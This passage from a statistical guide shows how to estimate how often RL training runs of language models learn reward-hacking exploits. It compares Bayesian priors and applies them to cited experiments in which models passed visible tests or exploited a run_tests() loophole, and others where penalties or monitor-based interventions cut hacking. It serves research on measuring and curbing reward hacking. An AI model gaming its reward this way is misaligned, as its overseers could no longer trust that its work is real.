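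The uniform and Jeffreys priors give the same posterior mean when exactly half the runs exploit. When fewer than half do, the uniform prior gives the higher mean, because it adds the equivalent of one more run than the Jeffreys prior does, counted as half exploit and half clean. The gap is (0.5 − Jeffreys mean)/(n + 2), where n is the number of runs, so it is always smaller than 0.5/(n + 2).

The largest possible gap between the posterior means under the two priors is 1/12, or 0.083, which occurs when there are only one or two runs and they all turn out the same way. With at least one exploit and one clean run, the largest gap is 1/28, or 0.036. This occurs with one or four exploits in five runs, and with one or five in six. With ten runs, the gap is 0.030 for one exploit and 0.015 for three. The posterior standard deviation after one exploit in five runs is about 0.16 under either prior,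 more than four times the gap for that result.

### Tail probabilities and interval ends

The two posteriors can disagree much more about whether p is small. These are the figures for 1 of 5:

| After one exploit in five runs | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| Probability that p is below 0.01 | 0.15% | 0.76% |
| Probability that p is below 0.05 | 3.3% | 7.8% |
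| Probability that p is below 0.20 | 34% | 45% |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The ratio of the Jeffreys posterior density to the uniform one is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The ratio of the two posterior probabilities that p is below a threshold therefore rises as the threshold falls, from 2.4 at 0.05 to 5 at 0.01. This has little effect on the posterior mean, because moving a few per cent of the probability from 0.05 to 0.01 changes the mean by only about 0.001. Either prior is adequate for a rough estimate of p, but a team that will act only if p is very probably above 5% should calculate that probability under both.

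Two priors can give the same mean but different intervals. After 5 exploits in 10 runs, the uniform and Jeffreys priors both give a mean of exactly 0.5, but the 95% interval is 0.23 to 0.77 under the uniform prior and 0.22 to 0.78 under the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys interval is wider because that prior carries the weight of one fewer run.

How the interval is built can matter as much as the prior. Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommended the Jeffreys interval in 2001 for its good average coverage. They also offer a modified version that sets the lower end to zero when there is exactly one success, to correct a dip in coverage for very small p. For 1 exploit in 5 runs, this lowers the end from 0.023 to 0, slightly more than the switch from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior did.

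### Bounds on the distance between posteriors

A single number can also summarise how far apart two whole posteriors are. *Distances between nested densities and a measure of the impact* (Ley, Reinert and Swan, 2015) uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one posterior into the other by moving probability along the line from 0 to 1, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it travels. It also equals the area between the two cumulative curves, which show the probability that p lies below each threshold.

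This is why the distance can be small even when the curves differ substantially at one threshold. After 1 exploit in 5 runs, the area between the curves is about 0.036, although they are 0.11 apart at p = 0.2. They almost coincide above p = 0.6.

The distance is at least the difference between the two means, because shifting the average position of the sand by some amount takes at least that much work. The upper bound comes from Stein's method, a technique for comparing probability distributions. For a given distribution, the method constructs an operation that turns each function in a large family into one whose average under that distribution is zero. If the average under a second distribution is not zero, the size of that average indicates how far apart the two distributions are.

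Two posteriors from the same runs share a likelihood, which cancels when they are compared, leaving only the slope of the logarithm of the ratio between the priors. Ley and colleagues average the size of this slope over the values of p, with weights that shrink as the number of runs grows, to get an upper bound on the distance between the posteriors. If the slope never changes sign, so that the ratio only rises or only falls as p increases, the distance and its upper bound both equal the difference between the posterior means. Otherwise, that difference is a lower bound. The ratio of the Jeffreys to the uniform prior is U-shaped, so its slope changes sign and the two bounds differ. When 1 of 5 runs exploits, the lower bound is 0.036 and the upper bound is 0.059.

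The lower bound is usually the better guide to the actual distance. Ghaderinezhad, Ley and Serrien (2020), in *The Wasserstein Impact Measure (WIM)*, simulated binomial data with 10 to 200 trials and success rates from 0.05 to 0.95. The actual distances were very close to the lower bound, which for these two priors is the gap between the posterior means. The bound is less accurate near k = n/2, where the means nearly agree but the widths differ. After 5 exploits in 10 runs, the lower bound is zero, but the distance is still only about 0.005.

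Ghaderinezhad and colleagues also describe the neutral prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3), as having a low impact and being very close to the uniform prior. This description conflicts with their own formula. After 1 exploit in 5 runs, the neutral prior's posterior mean is 0.050 below the uniform prior's, compared with 0.036 below for the Jeffreys prior and 0.086 below for Haldane's.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1986 that, under certain conditions, the choice of prior stops mattering in large samples. *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (2021), a review, presents the newer bounds as a complement to that theorem for fixed and often small samples. Ghaderinezhad and Ley (2018), in *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics*, extended the bounds to any two priors and found in their examples that the distance between the resulting posteriors shrinks in proportion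 to 1/n. The posterior standard deviation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so the disagreement between priors becomes a smaller part of the total uncertainty as n grows. At n = 5, however, the disagreement can still be large if one of the priors carries as much weight as twenty runs.

### Which runs to count

Twenty real training runs show how the choice of prior compares with an analyst's other decisions. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B ten times with a penalty on suspected cheating and ten times without. These runs reproduce an earlier experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, and the penalty came from a different probe, not from the group's own monitor, which most of the paper is about. The model wrote solutions to short Python problems. The prompt included one test, and the model earned reward for passing it. The other tests were hidden.

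After 120 steps, Jiang and colleagues tested each model on 60 separate problems and sorted the runs into three groups. They counted a run as collapsed if its model passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of the problems. They counted a run as hacking if the share of problems on which its model passed the visible test was more than 0.3 higher than the share on which it passed every test. They labelled the rest alive and honest. They needed the collapsed group because a model that solves nothing has no difference between the two shares and would otherwise count as honest.

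| End state | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 1 |
| Alive and honest | 1 | 7 |

Without the penalty, the count is 7 of 10 if collapsed runs are included and 7 of 8 if they are excluded. The table below gives the posterior mean for each count, with the 95% interval in brackets. The Jeffreys intervals follow from the tables of Brown and colleagues. The last row uses an informative prior, Beta(1, 19), which a researcher might adopt after seeing one exploit in twenty runs of a related environment.

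| Prior | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.67 (0.39 to 0.89) | 0.80 (0.52 to 0.97) |
| Jeffreys | 0.68 (0.39 to 0.91) | 0.83 (0.55 to 0.99) |
| Beta(1, 19) | 0.27 (0.13 to 0.44) | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.46) |

Switching between the uniform and Jeffreys priors moves the posterior mean by 0.015 when 7 of 10 runs exploit and by 0.033 when 7 of 8 do. Dropping the two collapsed runs, which changes 7 of 10 to 7 of 8, moves the mean by 0.13 under the uniform prior and 0.15 under the Jeffreys prior. In this example, whether the collapsed runs are counted matters at least four times as much as which of the two priors is used.

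The two counts estimate different probabilities, so more runs of the same recipe would not settle which denominator is right. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* lists discarding or replacing runs among the common errors in the field. That is a good reason to report 7 of 10 first and to give 7 of 8 only as the figure for runs that did not collapse.

Whether the denominator matters more than the prior depends on how many runs exploit. Dropping one collapsed run raises the uniform mean by (k + 1)/((n + 1)(n + 2)), while switching to the Jeffreys prior changes it by |n/2 − k|/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The first change is larger when k exceeds n/4 − 1/2, or roughly when more than a quarter of the runs exploit. The two changes are equal in size for the penalty runs, where 2 of 10 hacked and one collapsed. Their mean under the uniform prior is 0.25. Dropping the collapsed run raises it to 0.27,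 and switching to the Jeffreys prior lowers it to 0.23.

The estimate also depends on the criterion for an exploit. One of the two penalty runs that count as hacking had a difference of 0.33 between the two pass rates, just above the cut-off of 0.3, and another run had a difference of 0.25. A cut-off of 0.35 would give 1 of 10 and a cut-off of 0.2 would give 3 of 10, so the uniform mean ranges from 0.17 to 0.33 depending on the cut-off. Changing the label of one run always moves the uniform mean by 1/(n + 2), which is more than twice the largest possible gap between the two default priors' means for the same n.

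The runs without a penalty are less sensitive to this cut-off, since the difference was at least 0.88 in all seven hacking runs. They are sensitive to the threshold for collapse, though, because of the single run labelled alive and honest. Its model passed the visible test on five of the 60 problems and did not pass every test on any of them. With a threshold of 10% instead of 5%, that run would have counted as collapsed too, and all seven remaining runs would have been hacking.

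### How many runs outweigh an informative prior

The Beta(1, 19) prior reverses the conclusion. After 7 of 10 runs exploit, the probability that p exceeds 0.5 is 89% under the uniform prior and 0.4% under Beta(1, 19). The 95% interval under Beta(1, 19) excludes the observed share of 0.7. The denominator hardly matters under such a strong prior, with posterior means of 0.27 and 0.29 for the two counts.

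After 7 exploits in 10 runs, the distance between the posteriors from the uniform and Beta(1, 19) priors is exactly 0.40, the difference between their means. The two are equal because the ratio of the Beta(1, 19) prior to the uniform prior falls steadily as p rises, which makes the lower and upper bounds of Ley and colleagues coincide. The distance is more than twenty times the difference between the uniform and Jeffreys posterior means, which is 0.015.

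The weight of the data in the posterior mean is n/(n + 20), which reaches one half at 20 runs, so the data outweigh this prior only from the 21st run. Deng and colleagues reported 49 processor-hours per run for their 4-billion-parameter model, and at that rate 21 runs would take about 1,000 processor-hours. The estimate would then lie only about halfway between the prior mean of 0.05 and the observed share. The next table shows how slowly it approaches that share if 70% of runs continue to exploit.

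| Runs | Weight of the data against Beta(1, 19) | Mean with Beta(1, 19) | Mean with uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 240 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Bringing the mean within 0.05 of the observed share takes 240 runs with Beta(1, 19). In principle six are enough with the uniform prior.

Most of this effect comes from how many runs the prior counts for. A Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior also has a mean of 0.05 but counts for only two runs. After 7 exploits in 10 runs, it gives a posterior mean of 0.59, close to the uniform prior's 0.67. A researcher who is confident that exploits are rare, but has only a hunch to go on, could use a prior like this without outweighing the data from ten runs.

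A prior's sample size is an incomplete measure of its influence. *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (2025) recovered the usual effective sample size of a + b for a Beta(a, b) prior in a test where the prior mean equalled the true rate. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, distinguish how much information a prior contains from how much it changes a particular analysis. For example, a Beta(14, 6) prior counts for twenty runs, but its mean is 0.7, so after 7 exploits in 10 runs it would leave the estimate at the observed rate of 0.7.

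Beta(1, 19), by contrast, is equivalent to the uniform prior plus 18 clean runs. Someone who started from the uniform prior and saw 7 exploits in 10 runs would expect about 12 exploits in the next 18. They would put the chance of 18 clean runs at about 1 in 26,000, so the prior lowers the estimate by an amount that 18 real runs almost never would.

Jones and colleagues propose a measure of the prior's influence that takes the observed data into account. They add simulated runs to the real ones and find how many bring an analysis with a baseline prior, such as the uniform, closest to the analysis with the informative prior. Ghaderinezhad and colleagues found this measure highly variable for binomial data, so the difference between posterior means is probably more useful when there are only a few runs.

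A prior can badly distort the exploit probability estimated for each of two sets of runs but have little effect on the probability that one set's is higher. Take the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, with collapsed runs included. Under independent uniform priors for the two arms, the posterior means are 0.67 without the penalty and 0.25 with it, and the probability that the penalty lowers p is 98.5%. Under Beta(1, 19) priors for both arms, the means fall to 0.27 and 0.10, but that probability is still 96%.

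## When no run, or every run, finds the exploit

Default priors disagree most when every run has the same outcome. If none of five runs finds the exploit, the observed share is 0, but few researchers would conclude that the exploit is impossible, so they need a prior to get a small positive estimate. The posterior mean is 0.14 under the uniform prior and 0.08 under the Jeffreys prior.

This gap widens in relative terms as clean runs accumulate. After n clean runs the uniform mean is 1/(n + 2) and the Jeffreys mean is 0.5/(n + 1), so the uniform mean is 2(n + 1)/(n + 2) times as large. The ratio is 1.6 for three runs and 1.8 for ten, and it approaches 2 as n grows. If exactly one of the n runs finds the exploit, the ratio stays below 4/3. The absolute difference shrinks from 0.075 after three clean runs to 0.038 after ten. But a laboratory that has seen ten clean runs and plans a hundred more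 would still expect about eight hacked models under the uniform prior and about five under the Jeffreys prior.

### Upper bounds and the rule of three

After a count of zero, the natural question is how large p could still be. A 95% upper bound answers it with the value that p falls below with posterior probability 95%. Under the uniform prior, n clean runs give a Beta(1, n + 1) posterior, whose density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The probability that p exceeds some value u is then (1 − u)^(n+1). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

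u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)).

The Jeffreys posterior is Beta(1/2, n + 1/2). Its bound comes from Student's t distribution, the bell-shaped curve behind the t-test. If T follows that distribution with ν degrees of freedom, its density is proportional to (1 + T²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2). Let p = T²/(ν + T²), so that 1 − p = 1/(1 + T²/ν). Changing variables from T to p gives a density proportional to

p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(ν/2−1),

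which is Beta(1/2, ν/2). With ν = 2n + 1, this is exactly the Jeffreys posterior. Large values of p correspond to values of T far from zero in either direction, so the top 5% of p matches the outer 2.5% on each side of T. The bound is therefore

u = t²/(2n + 1 + t²),

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t with 2n + 1 degrees of freedom. For five clean runs, t is 2.20 with 11 degrees of freedom, and u is 4.84/15.84, or 0.31.

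| Clean runs | Uniform | Jeffreys | Neutral | Beta(1, 19) | Classical | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The classical bound is the value of p at which n clean runs would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The uniform bound after n clean runs therefore equals the classical bound after n + 1. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the classical bound is close to 3/n when n is large. This approximation is known as the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits Jovanovic and Levy with the Bayesian version for the uniform prior, 3/(n + 1).

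The approximations 3/n and 3/(n + 1) are too inaccurate to use for a handful of runs. After three clean runs, 3/n gives an upper bound of 1, which excludes nothing, and 3/(n + 1) gives 0.75, while the exact bound under the uniform prior is 0.53. For large n, the upper bound is about 3/n under the uniform prior, 1.9/n under the Jeffreys prior and 1.5/n under the neutral prior, so the uniform bound stays more than one and a half times the Jeffreys bound however many clean runs accumulate.

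The choice of prior affects how much compute a team needs. Pushing the upper bound below 0.10 takes 28 clean runs under the uniform prior and 18 under the Jeffreys prior. That is a difference of ten runs, although the uniform prior counts for only one more run than the Jeffreys prior.

Forecasts differ just as much. After five clean runs, the chance that ten more are clean is 6/16 under the uniform prior, so the chance of at least one exploit is 62%. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of ten clean runs is 5.5/6 × 6.5/7 × … × 14.5/15, or 0.59, so the chance of at least one exploit is 41%. Under the neutral prior, it is 31%.

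After five clean runs, Beta(1, 19) gives a 29% chance that at least one of the next ten runs finds the exploit. The neutral prior gives almost the same figure, although it counts for only two-thirds of a run and Beta(1, 19) counts for twenty. The upper bounds are still far apart, at 0.25 for the neutral prior and 0.12 for Beta(1, 19). The neutral posterior puts a lot of probability very close to zero and has a long tail of larger values, while the Beta(1, 19) posterior has most of its probability at values of a few per cent.

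### When every run exploits

Under any Beta(a, a) prior, the posterior for p when all n runs find the exploit is the mirror image of the posterior when none do, because swapping p with 1 − p leaves the prior unchanged. The 95% lower bound for p after n exploiting runs is therefore one minus the 95% upper bound after n clean runs.

Such counts are common in environments that researchers build to study reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B ten times in each set-up. Their coding environment has the run_tests() loophole, and all ten runs without a countermeasure learned to exploit it. The lower bound for p is 0.76 under the uniform prior, 0.83 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.86 under the neutral prior. The probability that an eleventh run would not learn the exploit is 1/12 under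 the uniform prior and 1/22 under the Jeffreys prior.

If 10 of 10 baseline runs found the exploit and a countermeasure did nothing, the probability of three clean runs would be 0.3% under the uniform prior and 0.1% under the Jeffreys prior. With such a baseline, even three clean runs can therefore provide strong evidence that a countermeasure has some effect, under either prior. But the baseline is specific to one recipe. When Wong and colleagues used an easier set of problems, only 60% of the runs without a countermeasure learned the exploit.

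With an asymmetric prior, the estimates after all-clean and all-exploiting runs are not mirror images. Beta(1, 19) gives a posterior mean of 0.03 after ten clean runs, but only 0.37 after ten exploiting ones.

### The dispute over zero counts

The statisticians Frank Tuyl, Richard Gerlach and Kerrie Mengersen have defended the uniform prior, also called the Bayes-Laplace prior, for cases like these. Their 2008 paper, *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, examined the case of zero events. Kerman summarises their criticism as being that a beta prior with a parameter below 1 seems to affect the posterior too much.

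After three clean runs, the probability that p is below 0.01 is 4% under the uniform prior, 20% under the Jeffreys prior and 35% under the neutral prior. Three runs provide little evidence that p is that low, because all three would come out clean 97% of the time if p were 0.01 and 86% of the time if p were 0.05. Most of the 20% comes from the shape of the Jeffreys prior, which assigned a probability of 6% to values below 0.01 before any runs, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. The clean runs then roughly tripled that 6%.

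*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) also supports the uniform prior over other noninformative priors. *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (Tuyl, 2017) makes a similar case for outcomes with more than two categories, as when researchers sort runs into hacking, collapsed and honest. Tuyl again found other default priors inadequate when a category had a count of zero, and saw no need to depart from the uniform prior.

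Kerman objects that the uniform prior can put as much as 74% of the posterior above the observed rate. That figure is the limit for one event in n trials as n grows. The posterior distribution of n × p then approaches a gamma distribution, and the probability that p exceeds the observed rate of 1/n rises from 59% with three trials towards 2/e, or 74%.

The 74% figure is not an argument against the uniform prior when no run finds the exploit, because every beta prior with positive parameters, including the neutral prior, then puts the whole posterior above the observed rate of zero. In Kerman's view, the posterior quantiles after a zero count, measured in units of 1/n, depend only on the prior.

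The two criticisms are compatible, since one concerns a count of zero and the other concerns small positive counts. But an analyst could not satisfy both by using the uniform prior for 0 of 5 and the neutral prior for 1 of 5, because a prior cannot depend on the observed count.

When no run finds the exploit, the uniform prior seems the better default if the purpose is to limit a risk. Its bound is the closest to the classical one, and it does not strongly favor one value of p over another when a few runs could never distinguish them. If p were 0.31, the Jeffreys bound for five clean runs, all five would still be clean 16% of the time. If p were 0.39, the uniform bound, this would happen 8% of the time. However, this argument for the uniform prior rests on caution, which has its own problems.

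### Candid estimates and cautious ones

Winkler and colleagues reject the search for a default prior. They argue that when common priors give such different answers to the same data, none of them is really noninformative, and the analyst should base the prior on what is known about the case.

One of their examples concerns a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make tissue show up on scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 patients per 10,000, or 0.15%. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Someone who compared that bound with 0.15% would stay with the old agent, even though the new one has caused no serious reactions.

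Winkler and colleagues chose an informative prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits these choices and has the same weight as data from 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three. When they varied the prior sample size from 1 to 5,000 and kept the mean at 0.15%, the upper bound never rose above 0.4%.

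They object to default priors because a symmetric prior gives a probability of one half to values of p above 0.5, which would be absurd for a drug reaction. This objection is weaker for exploits. All ten runs without a countermeasure in Wong and colleagues' coding environment learned the exploit, so a high p is a realistic possibility in a new environment with a similar flaw. A researcher with good reason to think that exploits are rare in a particular environment is closer to the radiologist's position.

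The other example shows how a cautious bound can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her parents needed the probability that she had the disorder. By Bayes' theorem, it is

prevalence × sensitivity / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate).

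The prevalence was about 1 in 250,000, and the sensitivity, the share of affected babies whom the test detects, was 0.999. The false-positive rate was unknown, but there were no false positives in 13,000 babies, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000. With that value, the probability that Casey had the disorder is about 0.017 (the paper prints 0.018). With the observed false-positive rate of zero, the probability would be 1.

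A high estimate of the false-positive rate avoids overstating the test's accuracy, but it makes the disorder look less likely, which raises the risk of missing it in a child who has it. After consulting medical experts, Winkler and colleagues used a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate. The posterior mean was 1/14,000, which makes the probability of the disorder 0.053, about three times as high as under the higher estimate.

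Most of this change comes from replacing the bound with a mean, and little from the informative prior. The posterior mean under the uniform prior, 1/13,002, would have given 0.049. The Jeffreys prior would have given 0.094, because its posterior mean for the false-positive rate is half as large. So even after 13,000 observations, the choice between these two default priors changes the answer by nearly a factor of two.

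The same mistake can occur when comparing recipes. Suppose an existing recipe has produced no exploits in five runs, and a replacement has produced one in five. A cautious researcher might use 0.39, the upper bound under a uniform prior, as the existing recipe's p. The replacement, with a posterior mean of 0.29, would then look safer, although its record is worse. Comparing the two posterior means, 0.14 and 0.29, avoids this mistake. An upper bound is useful for deciding whether a single recipe is safe enough, but a calculation that takes p as an input should use the whole posterior, or its mean when the result depends only on the chance of an exploit in one further run.

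### An exploit that cannot be reached

Sometimes a researcher suspects that p is exactly zero, for example because a patch may have removed the flaw from the grader. The prior then needs a point mass at p = 0, with the remaining probability spread over the other values.

Jeffreys put equal masses at p = 0 and p = 1 but was unsure how large they should be. Robert and colleagues report that he considered one half at each extreme too large (it would leave nothing for the values in between) and one quarter "not unreasonable" but too low. José Bernardo later put a mass of one half at a single extreme, on information-theoretic grounds. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* applies both versions to products that pass every test, which is the same problem as a recipe whose runs never exploit, with the two outcomes swapped. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024),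 in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, acknowledged that a count of zero may call for a point mass and proposed a slightly different way to include one. Their support for the uniform prior therefore applies to p when it is not exactly zero.

Let w be the prior probability that p = 0, and let c be the probability that the rest of the prior gives to n clean runs. If p is zero, clean runs are certain, so Bayes' theorem gives

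P(p = 0 after n clean runs) = w/(w + (1 − w)c).

If the rest of the prior is uniform, c is 1/(n + 1). A 50% prior probability that p = 0 then rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n clean runs, or 80% after three. If the rest of the prior is Beta(1, 19), c is 19/(19 + n), and three clean runs raise the probability from 50% to only 54%.

| Clean runs | P(p = 0), rest uniform | P(p = 0), rest Beta(1, 19) |
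|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 54% |
| 5 | 86% | 56% |
| 10 | 92% | 60% |

The gap arises because clean runs support p = 0 only to the extent that they would be surprising if p were above 0. Under a uniform distribution, a reachable exploit turns up in half of all runs on average, so three clean runs in a row have a probability of only 1/4. Under Beta(1, 19), the average is one run in twenty, so three clean runs would be unsurprising. The 80% figure therefore results mostly from assuming that any reachable exploit is easy to find.

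The forecasts differ less than these percentages do. After three clean runs, both versions give a 14% chance of at least one exploit in the next ten. With the uniform distribution, the exploit is probably out of reach, but a model that can reach it will probably do so often. With Beta(1, 19), the exploit is almost as likely to be within reach as not, but a model that can reach it will probably do so only rarely. The uniform version gives a higher chance of an exploit on the next run, 4% against 2%, although it puts more probability on p being zero.

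Without a point mass, the uniform prior gives a 71% chance of at least one exploit in those ten runs, and any point mass lowers that forecast considerably. The size of w therefore needs evidence, such as an inspection of the grader's code. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities* cautions that an opponent could challenge a prior of this kind in an adversarial setting, and a developer who needs a recipe to look safe has a motive to choose a large w. Even with a point mass, no practical number of runs could distinguish an impossible exploit from one with a one-in-a-million chance per run.

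Haldane's prior behaves like an extreme version of the point mass. It gives no proper posterior after n clean runs, but Robert and colleagues note that Jeffreys took the infinite area near zero to mean that all the probability sits at p = 0. On that reading, a single clean run would make the researcher certain that the exploit could never occur. With an explicit point mass, the researcher at least has to state how much certainty came from the prior.

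### Three clean runs, then four hacks in ten

Two studies by one team allow a rough test of these priors on real training runs. In *Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda tried an intervention that kept answers labelled as hacks out of the weight updates. With accurate labels it appeared to work. After training, hacks made up an average of 0.9% of answers across three runs, so no run can have had a rate above 2.7%. The rate reached 40% to 60% in most runs where hacking broke out, so hacking is counted as having broken out in 0 of these 3 runs.

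Wong and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of intervention with ten seeds, and hacking occurred in four of them. After no hacks in three runs, the probability of four or more hacks in ten further runs was 21% under the uniform prior, 12% under the Jeffreys prior, 8% under the neutral prior and 0.6% under Beta(1, 19). The later result would have greatly surprised someone who had started from Beta(1, 19), but not someone who had started from the uniform prior.

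Differences between the studies weaken this test. The runs in the later study lasted 400 steps instead of 200, which may have raised p. If two of the four outbreaks came after step 200, the comparable count would be 2 of 10. The chance of two or more outbreaks in 10 runs was 49% under the uniform prior, 31% under the Jeffreys prior, 22% under the neutral prior and 9% under Beta(1, 19). The 2025 study also used an earlier version of the environment. The later criterion for a hacked run includes runs whose answers degenerated, although the paper describes all four cases as outbreaks of reward hacking.

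The two counts could, however, have come from the same p. If all thirteen runs had used a single recipe and four of them had hacked, the chance that the first three were all clean would be 29%. The count of 0 of 3 also doesn't show that hacking answers were slowly becoming more frequent in some of the earlier study's runs with this intervention. A longer run would have given that trend more time to develop.

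The three clean runs were evidence that the intervention had an effect. In *Steering RL Training*, all three baseline runs, which had no countermeasure, learned the exploit. If the intervention had changed nothing, the probability of three clean runs would have been 2.9% under the uniform prior and 1.6% under the Jeffreys prior. But the clean runs did not show that p had fallen close to zero, because the upper bound after 0 of 3 was still 0.53 under the uniform prior and 0.44 under the Jeffreys prior.

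The baseline runs also test the priors on the opposite case, where every run finds the exploit. Without a countermeasure, all 3 runs in the earlier study found it, as did all 10 in the later study, where the runs were again longer. The U-shaped priors do better here because, after several identical results, they assign a higher probability to getting the same result again. The table gives the probability of each count in the later study under each prior, after updating on the earlier three runs.

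| Prior | 4 of 10 after 0 of 3 | 10 of 10 after 3 of 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.4% | 29% | 2.4% |
| Jeffreys | 4.8% | 50% | 2.4% |
| Neutral | 3.3% | 61% | 2.0% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 0.5% | 0.0004% | below 0.00001% |

The product is the probability of both later counts if the two values of p are independent. It is the same to two significant figures for the uniform and Jeffreys priors, because the intervention runs favour the uniform prior by a factor of 1.8 and the baseline runs favour the Jeffreys prior by almost the same factor. Two sequences are hardly enough to settle which default prior suits reward hacking. A researcher who looked only at the intervention runs would have been too confident in the uniform prior.

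Beta(1, 19) does badly on both sequences. After three hacks in three runs, the probability of a hack in every one of the next ten runs is still only about 1 in 226,000 under this prior. The prior has the weight of twenty imaginary runs, but it isn't based on data from any similar environment.

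## Building a prior from runs in related environments

For an informative prior with a better basis than Beta(1, 19), the analyst can set a and b using expert judgement or completed runs from a related training set-up, called a reference environment. If the analyst uses old runs, they must also decide how much each one should count. Methods for this come mostly from clinical trials, where researchers often have results from similar patients in earlier studies.

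### Fitting a beta prior to a judgement

A beta distribution has two parameters, so two statements about p are usually enough to fix it. A convenient pair is the mean, m, and the 95th percentile, the value that the researcher is 95% sure p lies below. If s is the prior sample size, then

a = m × s and b = (1 − m) × s,

which leaves only s to find. Suppose a researcher expects about one run in five to exploit and is 95% sure that p is below 0.43. The mean is 0.2. Trying s = 5 gives Beta(1, 4), whose 95th percentile is 0.53, which is too high. Trying s = 20 gives Beta(4, 16) and 0.36, which is too low. With s = 10, Beta(2, 8) has a 95th percentile of 0.43. The researcher can now ask whether the judgement really deserves the weight of ten runs.

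Two statements about a beta prior, such as its mean and 95th percentile, may not determine it when the mean is below 5%. For example, Winkler and colleagues' Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior for the contrast agent has a mean of 0.15% and a 95th percentile of 0.75%, but a distribution of about Beta(0.22, 149) fits the same two figures. After 167 patients without a reaction, the first prior gives a posterior mean of 0.02% and the second gives 0.07%. Asking what the estimate would be if the first patient had a reaction would distinguish them, since the answer is 3.6% under the first prior and 0.8% under the second.

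Specifying only a prior's mean is even riskier. *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010) studies safety assessments of industrial equipment, where analysts often take an average failure rate and use a rule to make the rest of the prior as vague as possible. For a pump that fails to start once in a thousand attempts, the rule gives roughly Beta(0.498, 498), yet this prior has as much weight as data from almost 500 attempts. If the pump then failed in 25 of 50 attempts, the posterior mean would be only 0.05, about a tenth of the estimate from the Jeffreys prior.

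### What has to be similar

Reference runs seem to avoid these difficulties because their counts supply both the mean and the weight of the prior. If k₀ of n₀ reference runs contained an exploit, an analyst can update a uniform prior on those counts and use the result, Beta(1 + k₀, 1 + n₀ − k₀), as the prior for the new environment. This approach, called full borrowing, treats the reference runs as if they came from the new environment, so it assumes that the per-run exploit probability p is the same in both.

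The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) sets out what makes earlier data relevant. The patients, the treatment conditions, the outcome and how it was measured should all be similar. Old data may also have lost relevance because medical practice has changed. For training runs, the corresponding factors are the model, the loophole, the reward, task difficulty, training length and the criterion for counting a run.

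The model and the loophole affect p largely through exposure. A new model or a less obvious loophole could easily lower exposure so far that most runs never contain the exploit, as in the earlier illustration.

Some loopholes do not produce a comparable count of k₀ exploiting runs out of n₀ to borrow. In a medical chat environment that Wong and colleagues built, the exploit is to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The model already did this sometimes before training, so the researchers measured how often it did so afterwards, rather than how many runs learned to do it. *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) describes methods for combining yes-or-no outcomes with continuous ones, but one of them assumes that the two sets of standardised parameters are approximately equal.

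The reward determines how strongly training reinforces an exploit once it appears. Wong and colleagues compared their usual all-or-nothing reward in the coding environment with partial credit for each test passed. Partial credit gave the first 50 exploits a smaller advantage over other answers. Hacking took hold slightly later, though not significantly, and ended at about the same level. This change alone would justify only a modest discount. But two runs with partial credit collapsed into overlong answers, one of them in a version of the environment without the loophole. The group's criterion counts collapsed runs as hacking, so a run can be counted even when there was nothing to exploit.

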